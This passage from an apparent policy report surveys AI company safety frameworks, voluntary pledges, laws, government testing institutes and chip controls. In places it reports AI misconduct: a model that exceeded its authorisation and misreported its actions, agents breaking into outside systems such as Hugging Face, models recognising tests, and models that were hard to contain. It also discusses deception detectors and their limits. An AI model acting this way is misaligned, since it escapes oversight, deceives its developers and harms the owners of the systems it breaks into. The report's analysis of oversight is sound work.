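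Searching the training data also avoids relying on the model's word, and it did well in the hidden-goal experiment, so interpretability is not the only such check. Internal monitors also depend indirectly on behaviour, because researchers usually train and test them on examples labelled as honest or deceptive. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", then miss real strategic deception. Researchers can plant a deceptive goal and check whether a detector finds it, but they can't test the detector on a capable model hiding a harmful long-term goal of its own, because they have no confirmed case of one.

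## What AI companies have promised and done

The company that built a model usually still decides how to respond to the results of tests and internal monitoring. Most leading developers have a safety framework that sets out in advance how they will make these decisions.

### How a safety framework is meant to work

1. The company describes a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous. Guiding a novice through making a biological weapon is a common example.
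2. It tests each new model for that ability.
3. If the model has the ability, or the tests can't rule it out, the company must take a precaution, such as adding a stronger filter or guarding the model's weights (its parameters) better against theft.
4. If the precaution isn't ready, the company pauses. It holds back the release or, in the strictest versions, stops training.

The pause matters because, without it, the company has only promised to take precautions if they are ready in time. The first three steps have worked at least once, when three developers added their protections against biological misuse in 2025.

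Thresholds are often vague. If a framework rules out "significant" help without giving a number, the company can decide for itself whether a result like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's virus-protocol study counts. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the main developers, an expert panel recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

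Companies also judge their own results. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The panel could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release that the executives wanted. xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions.

Companies can also rewrite their own policies. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause if its models got ahead of its precautions. It retreated from this commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, according to the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some companies now make their restraint depend on what their competitors do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

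Some flexibility is sensible, since the first frameworks were guesses and companies shouldn't be stuck with bad rules. But a promise to pause requires nothing of a company until it applies, so a company that can delete it the week before has committed to little. Promises that depend on other companies keeping theirs are also fragile, because one company's withdrawal can release the rest. Suppose five companies each promise to keep a safeguard as long as the others do, and each has a 10% chance of dropping it for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one drops it, freeing the others to do the same, is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

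### How well companies kept their White House pledges

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. It counted only evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and news reports.

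Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363, or about 76%. This is moderate agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree on half. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, got 13%. Scores varied even more between pledges:

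| Pledge, or part of one | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% | Companies want customers to know this anyway |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither could pass automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
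| Share safety information with the government | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed |

Protecting weights matters because a thief who copies them can run the model without its filters or account checks. The low score for this pledge, 17%, may reflect secrecy more than weak security. A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence, and a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its weights. Still, for each part of the pledge, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably disclose more.

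Scores can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew this but gave the point because they had decided to reward any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

Even a perfect score would not show that the pledges changed how companies behaved. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than those that signed in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the pledges better, in which case much of the compliance would have happened without the pledges. They recommend that companies publish what they did to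 meet each pledge, so that others can judge whether their behaviour changed.

### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

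Companies have kept the first part fairly well, though slowly. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, and that number had more than doubled during the year. Z.ai, which signed under its old name, Zhipu AI, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026, and its panel was still asking Mistral, another signatory, for a full one. Some recent improvements came as American and European legal deadlines approached, so not all of the progress can be credited to the summit.

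The part about not developing or deploying a dangerous model matters much more. All four companies that have weakened their own pledges to pause signed it.

### What a C+ measures

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 is broader than the White House study and relies more on expert judgment. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators up to 3 June, partly by surveying the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

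eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the index with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies scored worst on "existential safety", which covers how they plan to handle the most extreme risks. In the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, the best grade in that domain is a D+, and six of the nine companies have an F.

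The grades are expert opinions, and readers can't see how far the experts disagreed because each expert's grades are confidential. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. A different panel might well have given a B or a D, so the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is weak evidence of a real difference. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones.

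The index measures policies, disclosures and test results, not harm. Models from its top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, broke into outside systems in the best-known incidents of 2026. That doesn't make the grades wrong, because both companies have unusually capable models, searched for incidents and published what they found. A company with an F may have had worse incidents that nobody noticed. But a buyer or government that treated a good grade as a sign of safe models would have been badly misled in the summer of 2026.

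### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions properly.

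This is one of the clearest public cases of a test result changing a decision about a frontier model. In July, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, had said that companies were now planning to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. One of them held a system back two months later, which counts against his remark. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit and notes that it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. He also argues that no private company should be making this decision.

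The role of OpenAI's framework is less clear. Doing worse than the last model is different from crossing a threshold that the company set beforehand. If executives simply judged that the model wasn't good enough, they could judge differently next time. It is also unclear how much staff could keep using the model internally.

This was also not a hard test of OpenAI's restraint. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so the company had commercial reasons to hold it back. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That model may actually behave better, or it may be better at recognizing when it is being tested, which OpenAI says its newer models often do.

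OpenAI made the decision after its agent had broken into Hugging Face and the whole industry was under scrutiny. A day later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If both accounts are right, the company became more careful only after something had gone wrong. Learning from a failure is better than not learning, but it won't help if the first failure is catastrophic.

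### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. Such a threshold makes sense because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. If models improve twice as fast, a warning sign that would have come eight months before a dangerous ability comes only four months before it.

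In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic changed its official position within about three months. The filing came five days after METR published its estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's work may have prompted the change, but Anthropic already had the underlying data and might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

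A company's admission of this to investors carries some weight, because misleading them is illegal. But companies also have strong reason to list as many risks as possible in such documents, so that nobody can later complain that they weren't warned. A leaked version of Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu.

Relying on expectations is cautious, because the rule then applies before the danger arrives. It is also convenient, because Anthropic doesn't have to say that its current models had already crossed the threshold, as METR had thought plausible in the summer. The big unknown is what Anthropic now does differently. If it added a precaution or delayed a training run because of the threshold, that would show that the framework had some effect on its conduct. The announcement alone shows only that the company is willing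 to say a threshold has been met. Outsiders would struggle to check even whether it has been met, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's decision became public, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. No Chinese or European developer signed.

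The one-page accord calls for four layers of protection, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

The original text had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the White House's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

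| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

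It is too early to judge the accord because none of these dates has passed. Even if every company meets every date, that will show only that the teams and auditors exist. The companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish, and they only aim to hold the board meeting.

The controls sound sensible. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a fair description of what went wrong in 2026. But these are internal standards, so a company could set them low enough to pass.

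Wang and colleagues recommended that pledges be precise, fitted to each company's business, and open to public checking. The accord is now more precise than the 2023 commitments, at least about dates. It does less well at fitting pledges to companies, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same list as OpenAI. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to check whether the auditor saw anything important.

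The accord will probably have the least effect on Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have safety teams and have given outside assessors access. It could have more effect on xAI, where the index's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If SpaceX has a working safety team and a well-informed auditor by spring, the accord will be part of the reason.

Another of the task force's projects may be more useful. At its first meeting, in October, the task force asked one of its members, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Incident records are so sparse that even a mediocre reporting system could help.

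### Does competition defeat restraint?

Many critics think none of this can last, because a company that holds back loses business to one that doesn't. In a simple example of the argument, two companies, A and B, are deciding whether to pause. If they make the same choice, they split a market worth 100 equally, but a company that carries on alone gets 80 of it. Each company that carries on also creates dangers that cost each company 25.

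| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −5, B gets 55 |
| A carries on | A gets 55, B gets −5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 5 by carrying on, and the same is true for B. So both carry on and end up with nothing, although both would have preferred a joint pause. This can happen even if neither company is wicked or mistaken about the danger.

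The commercial incentives are large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes companies that are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions and have to keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that he doesn't believe AI can be scaled up safely and that the top companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. Akshay Krishnaswamy of Palantir, a software company, replied that human willpower can find a way.

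The argument is about what each company gains by acting alone, so willpower doesn't answer it. Liability is a better reply, which Trump and others have pointed to. In the example, a company that expected to lose more than 5 in lawsuits or fines for carrying on would do better to pause, whatever its rival did. The same would be true if the company that caused the damage bore more of it, for example because customers left after an incident.

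So far the evidence mostly supports the critics. If competition erodes restraint, we would expect companies to drop their promises to pause even if rivals don't, and to tie their safeguards to what rivals do. That has happened. OpenAI's shelved model is a counterexample, but shelving it cost the company little. A much better test would be whether a company gives up a model that works well for its customers and earns a lot of money but puts other people at risk. There is no clear public case of a company doing that for long.

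Companies may soon face that choice. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Her more than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

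Anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the worried employees have seen models that nobody outside the company has, and many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if the company stopped. Their fears deserve serious attention, even though outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither company committed to a pause. Anthropic is right about internal models, and this weakens the case for the internal-only option. Holding a model back keeps it away from criminals, but the company can still use it to write code and do research, so it still gains from training the next one. Internal use also carries risks, since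 the break-in at Hugging Face began inside one of OpenAI's own tests.

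## Laws and government institutes

Laws apply even to companies that never promised anything, and a company can't rewrite them as it can its own safety framework. As of December 2026, the laws written for frontier models mostly require developers to disclose what they know about risks and follow their own procedures. They rarely set a level of safety that a model must reach.

| Rule | Main duty on developers | Enforcer | Highest penalty | Enforcement so far |
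|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, part on general-purpose models | Document models; for the most capable, also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Formal requests for information |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No publicly known case |
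| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None (takes effect 1 January 2027) |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None; developers may offer models for testing | Nobody | None | None |
| China's rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register before serving the public | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, fines under other laws | Hundreds of services registered |

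### Europe has the strongest powers

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose" for models that can handle many kinds of task. Since August 2025, companies that put a new one on the European market have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and developers of any model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce serious risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. A company that has to write down a danger may be more inclined to deal with it, and officials can compare the paperwork with the model.

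For a year nobody could enforce these duties. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix a problem and impose fines, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also keep a model off the European market.

So far, the office is known to have used only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The office's evaluation unit is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with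 a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff, who would struggle to examine every frontier model in depth.

The EU has postponed another part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. Many national authorities weren't ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to Yicai. The duties for frontier models remain in place, which limits how much the delay matters for catastrophic risk. It still has some relevance because the high-risk rules also cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure.

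### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review, these large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, review it every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. The bill's text also requires them to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. That duty is valuable because outsiders otherwise learn very little about models that a company hasn't released.

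A large developer can now be fined for breaking its own published framework, but the law doesn't stop it from changing the framework first. To delete a promise to pause, a company would only have to publish the new version and give its reasons.

The fine is also small. If a company saves $5 million by skipping a precaution and the state has a 10% chance of finding out, the expected fine is at most $100,000, so skipping it is still profitable. Under the European maximum, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would face an expected fine of up to €30 million for the same conduct. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to both figures, and for a large company they may well matter more than California's fine.

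The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. California said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because of how the law defines a critical incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside these definitions. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

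New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws with several other proposals and finds that the most demanding bills failed, while those that passed were more modest and mirrored what companies already did. Early versions of RAISE and intermediate versions of SB 53 required outside evaluations, but lawmakers removed the requirement from both. Illinois kept it in the law it enacted in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice, since large developers are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state.

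State AI laws may not last, because President Trump's administration wants a federal law with few requirements that would override them. In December 2025, he also ordered a task force to challenge them in court.

### In Washington, testing is voluntary

Trump's administration became more interested in safety after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets up the following procedure:

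1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can prepare.

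The purpose is to give defenders a head start. If a new model could find 1,000 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it fixed half of the remaining flaws every 15 days, 250 would be left after 30 days. That would be a real benefit, but it depends on patches reaching users and on the model's developer choosing to take part. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

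Outsiders can't judge the White House's arrangements for testing AI models. The White House finished them in August but still hadn't published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). One gap is the exemption for cheap open models, reported in the headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. British officials saw attackers using such models, among other tools, that autumn. The exemption is still defensible, because giving defenders a head start is most valuable when a model is the first to find new flaws, and cheap open models rarely are.

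The US government has used compulsion once. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using Mythos and its sister model Fable, according to CSIS. The block must have been incomplete or temporary, because the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July. But it shows that the US government can restrict a model overnight without a new law, at least for foreigners.

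### China registers services before launch

China's rules are stricter in one respect than any in the West. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. By March 2025, the agency had registered 346 services. However, the assessments focus on forbidden content, especially political content, so passing one is weak evidence that a model won't help with weapons or act against its developer's intentions.

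China has no general AI law. Its economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If those standards cover dangerous capabilities, officials could enforce them through the existing registration system.

### The government institutes

Laws that rely on disclosure need someone in government who can tell whether what a company discloses is true. Britain and the United States have both set up institutes for this.

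| | Yearly budget | Staff | Power to compel access | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | No | Tests of safeguards and hacking ability, reports on trends and incidents |
| US center (CAISSI) | $10 million | Very few, with no permanent head | No | Stopped publishing in 2026 |
| EU AI Office's evaluation unit | – | 36 | Yes | No published evaluations known |

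The British institute has produced much of the best public evidence about frontier models, including the jailbreak timings and the replay of Mythos 5's attack. But it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, and a company that dislikes its findings could withdraw that access. Testing can also create risk, as when the institute's own exercise exposed real people and organisations to AI agents.

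The American body, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and a successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had informally asked the center's staff to report to one of its offices. Critics worry officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the center will gain influence and money.

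Five developers have nonetheless agreed to let the center test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed first, followed by Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The results are not published, so outsiders don't know whether the tests have ever led a company to delay or change a model. The June order also gave the NSA, not the center, the decisive role in cyber testing. A House committee has advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

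The UK's AI institute has money and experts but no legal powers, while EU regulators have legal powers but too few staff. Combining the UK's resources with the EU's powers would probably help more than another disclosure law.

### What the laws have changed so far

Companies have published more safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But many of them had already promised one in Seoul, and the laws require roughly what the leading companies were doing, so some of this would have happened anyway. The laws probably had the largest effect on companies that had been slow to publish. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing developers just above SB 53's revenue threshold with developers just below it, though there may be too few of either for a clear result.

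Incident reporting has been more disappointing. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the public. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post". That was a few weeks before the AI Office had enforcement powers, so the next incident will be a fairer test. California may have received confidential reports of other incidents, which would be useful to officials but unavailable to the public.

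AI companies have also changed their conduct by giving government testers early access to their models, but they did so under voluntary agreements, not under any of these laws.

There is no evidence yet on whether these laws have reduced harm. The worst known incidents happened in the first year of SB 53, but models also became far more capable during that time, so the law may have failed or may have prevented something worse. All these laws require writing, publishing and reporting information, which can reduce harm only if somebody acts on it.

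### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have studied the effects of these controls more than those of any other AI policy. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and American companies design nearly all the best ones. If Chinese developers can't buy these chips, they should fall behind. The Commerce Department enforces the controls, and smugglers can go to prison.

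The economic costs are fairly well documented. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied American export controls on Chinese companies in general. Once a Chinese customer came under controls, its American suppliers became more likely to cut ties with Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't target. The affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and the study found no sign that supply chains moved to America or its allies.

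Grunewald and Fist (2025), at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers still brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are few public records of smuggling.

Researchers disagree most about whether the controls slowed Chinese AI. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that they were largely futile, citing a large model that Tencent could run on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the rules then allowed. But Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which Washington banned only a year later. The company's success a few months after Liang's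 statement is therefore poor proof that the controls failed, though it is often treated as proof.

A rough formula helps to explain why both sides can find support. If the controls cut a developer's computing power by a factor *k*, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every *T* months, then the developer reaches that ability late by

delay = *T* × log₂ *k*

With *k* at 4 and *T* at 8, the delay is 16 months. If smuggled chips double the developer's supply, *k* falls to 2 and the delay to 8 months. If methods instead improve twice as fast, *T* falls to 4 and the delay is also 8 months. These numbers are illustrative, but they imply that chip controls cause shorter delays as AI speeds up AI research. The formula leaves out that a developer can copy the leaders' methods and that a shortage may push Chinese companies to make better chips.

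Even proof that the export controls delay Chinese AI wouldn't show that they reduce catastrophic risk. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a longer lag gives society more time to prepare before anyone can download a model with dangerous abilities. But the controls may also encourage American companies to race ahead, and they make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on safety. No study has connected the controls to fewer attacks or accidents. American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue.

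### How much evidence a law needs

Lawmakers have little evidence about outcomes, so they have to decide how much they need before they act. In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that a "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence that the risk is real. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such a standard can stop anyone from gathering that evidence.

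Their main reason is that companies hold the data. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Casper and colleagues add that a lack of past disasters is easy to misread. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine flights about 39% of the time (0.9^9).

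They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The 2024 article did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 signatories, including a vice president at Meta. This was a bad lapse, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong, and many people without such ties agree with it.

The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should also help produce evidence, and that expert disagreement about a risk is a reason to look for evidence faster. Casper and colleagues want regulators to begin with duties that reveal information, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Both positions support a law like SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank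 usually sceptical of regulation, also supports such a law and considers compulsory transparency the right place to start.

What remains in dispute is whether a government should do something expensive, such as stopping a release, on thin evidence. Suppose a rule costs *C*, and would prevent a share *r* of a harm *H* that has a probability *p*. It is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

If *H* is $100 billion and *r* is 1%, a reporting rule that costs $10 million is worth it once *p* exceeds 1%. A rule that costs $500 million and works no better needs a *p* above 50%. Cheap rules can therefore be justified with much less evidence than expensive ones. But nobody knows *r* for any of these laws, and people whose estimates of *p* differ by a factor of a hundred will disagree about the expensive rules even if they accept the same principle.

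The history of other hazards offers some support to both sides. Tobacco fits Casper and colleagues' account well. Strong studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, because the product stayed on sale while its critics had to prove harm. Governments acted faster on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They agreed to limit these chemicals in 1987, before scientists had fully settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The agreement also required regular scientific reviews, which later led governments to tighten the limits.

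The history of saccharin better supports Bommasani and colleagues' position. After studies linked saccharin to cancer in rats, American regulators proposed banning it in 1977, but Congress required a warning label instead. Later research found that the effect in rats didn't carry over to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Casper and colleagues' historical examples are all hazards that turned out to be real, which makes waiting look worse than it would in a fairer sample.

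The history of drug regulation suggests that it matters more who has to supply the evidence. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, and a year later Congress made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more data. The company withdrew its application in 1962, and the United States avoided most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. Demanding proof didn't delay regulation in this case, because the company had to provide the proof before it could sell the drug.

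Frontier AI is currently regulated more like tobacco than like drugs, since developers may release a model unless someone else has a reason and the power to stop them. But drug-style approval would be difficult to apply to AI. A drug trial can measure harm directly in patients, whereas tests of a model measure proxies for harm, and the model may detect that it is being tested. A regulator that required proof of safety would have to block nearly every model or accept weak evidence.

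Reporting is easier to improve, and the Hugging Face break-in showed where SB 53's reporting rules fall short. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The state could require a report whenever a model breaks into an outside system, even if no one is hurt. Judging by the few serious cases that Anthropic found in its own records, an honest company would file only a handful of these reports a year.

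## People and papers: how large the field is

Few people know enough about frontier models to do the necessary work of reading incident reports, testing models and auditing companies. No official body counts them, so every figure for the size of the field is an estimate, usually involving a lot of guesswork.

### Where the figure of 1,100 comes from

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed recent estimate of the field's size, about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. About 600 FTEs are in technical research, and the other 500 are in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was about 400 FTEs, of which 300 were technical.

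He arrived at the new figures in four steps:

1. He listed the organisations he could find that work on AI safety, 70 of them technical and 49 non-technical.
2. He looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made an "intuitive guess" at its FTEs.
3. He noted the year in which each organisation began and assumed that it had been its present size ever since.
4. He added up the sizes for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals.

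The fitted curve for technical staff grows by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. The field has probably grown faster than that, because the third step keeps each organisation's headcount fixed, so the curve captures only the arrival of new organisations. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010, when it was a new start-up. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing this work, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high.

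His headline figures give a different growth rate. An increase from 400 people to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year. But the 2025 list includes organisations that were missing from the 2022 list, so 40% is probably too high.

### Who the count leaves out

Readers were surprised by how few company researchers McAleese found: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese had tried to count only teams that work on safety full time, and he accepted that many more people at these companies might work on it some of the time. His figure of 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute also looks low, since the institute had more than 100 that year.

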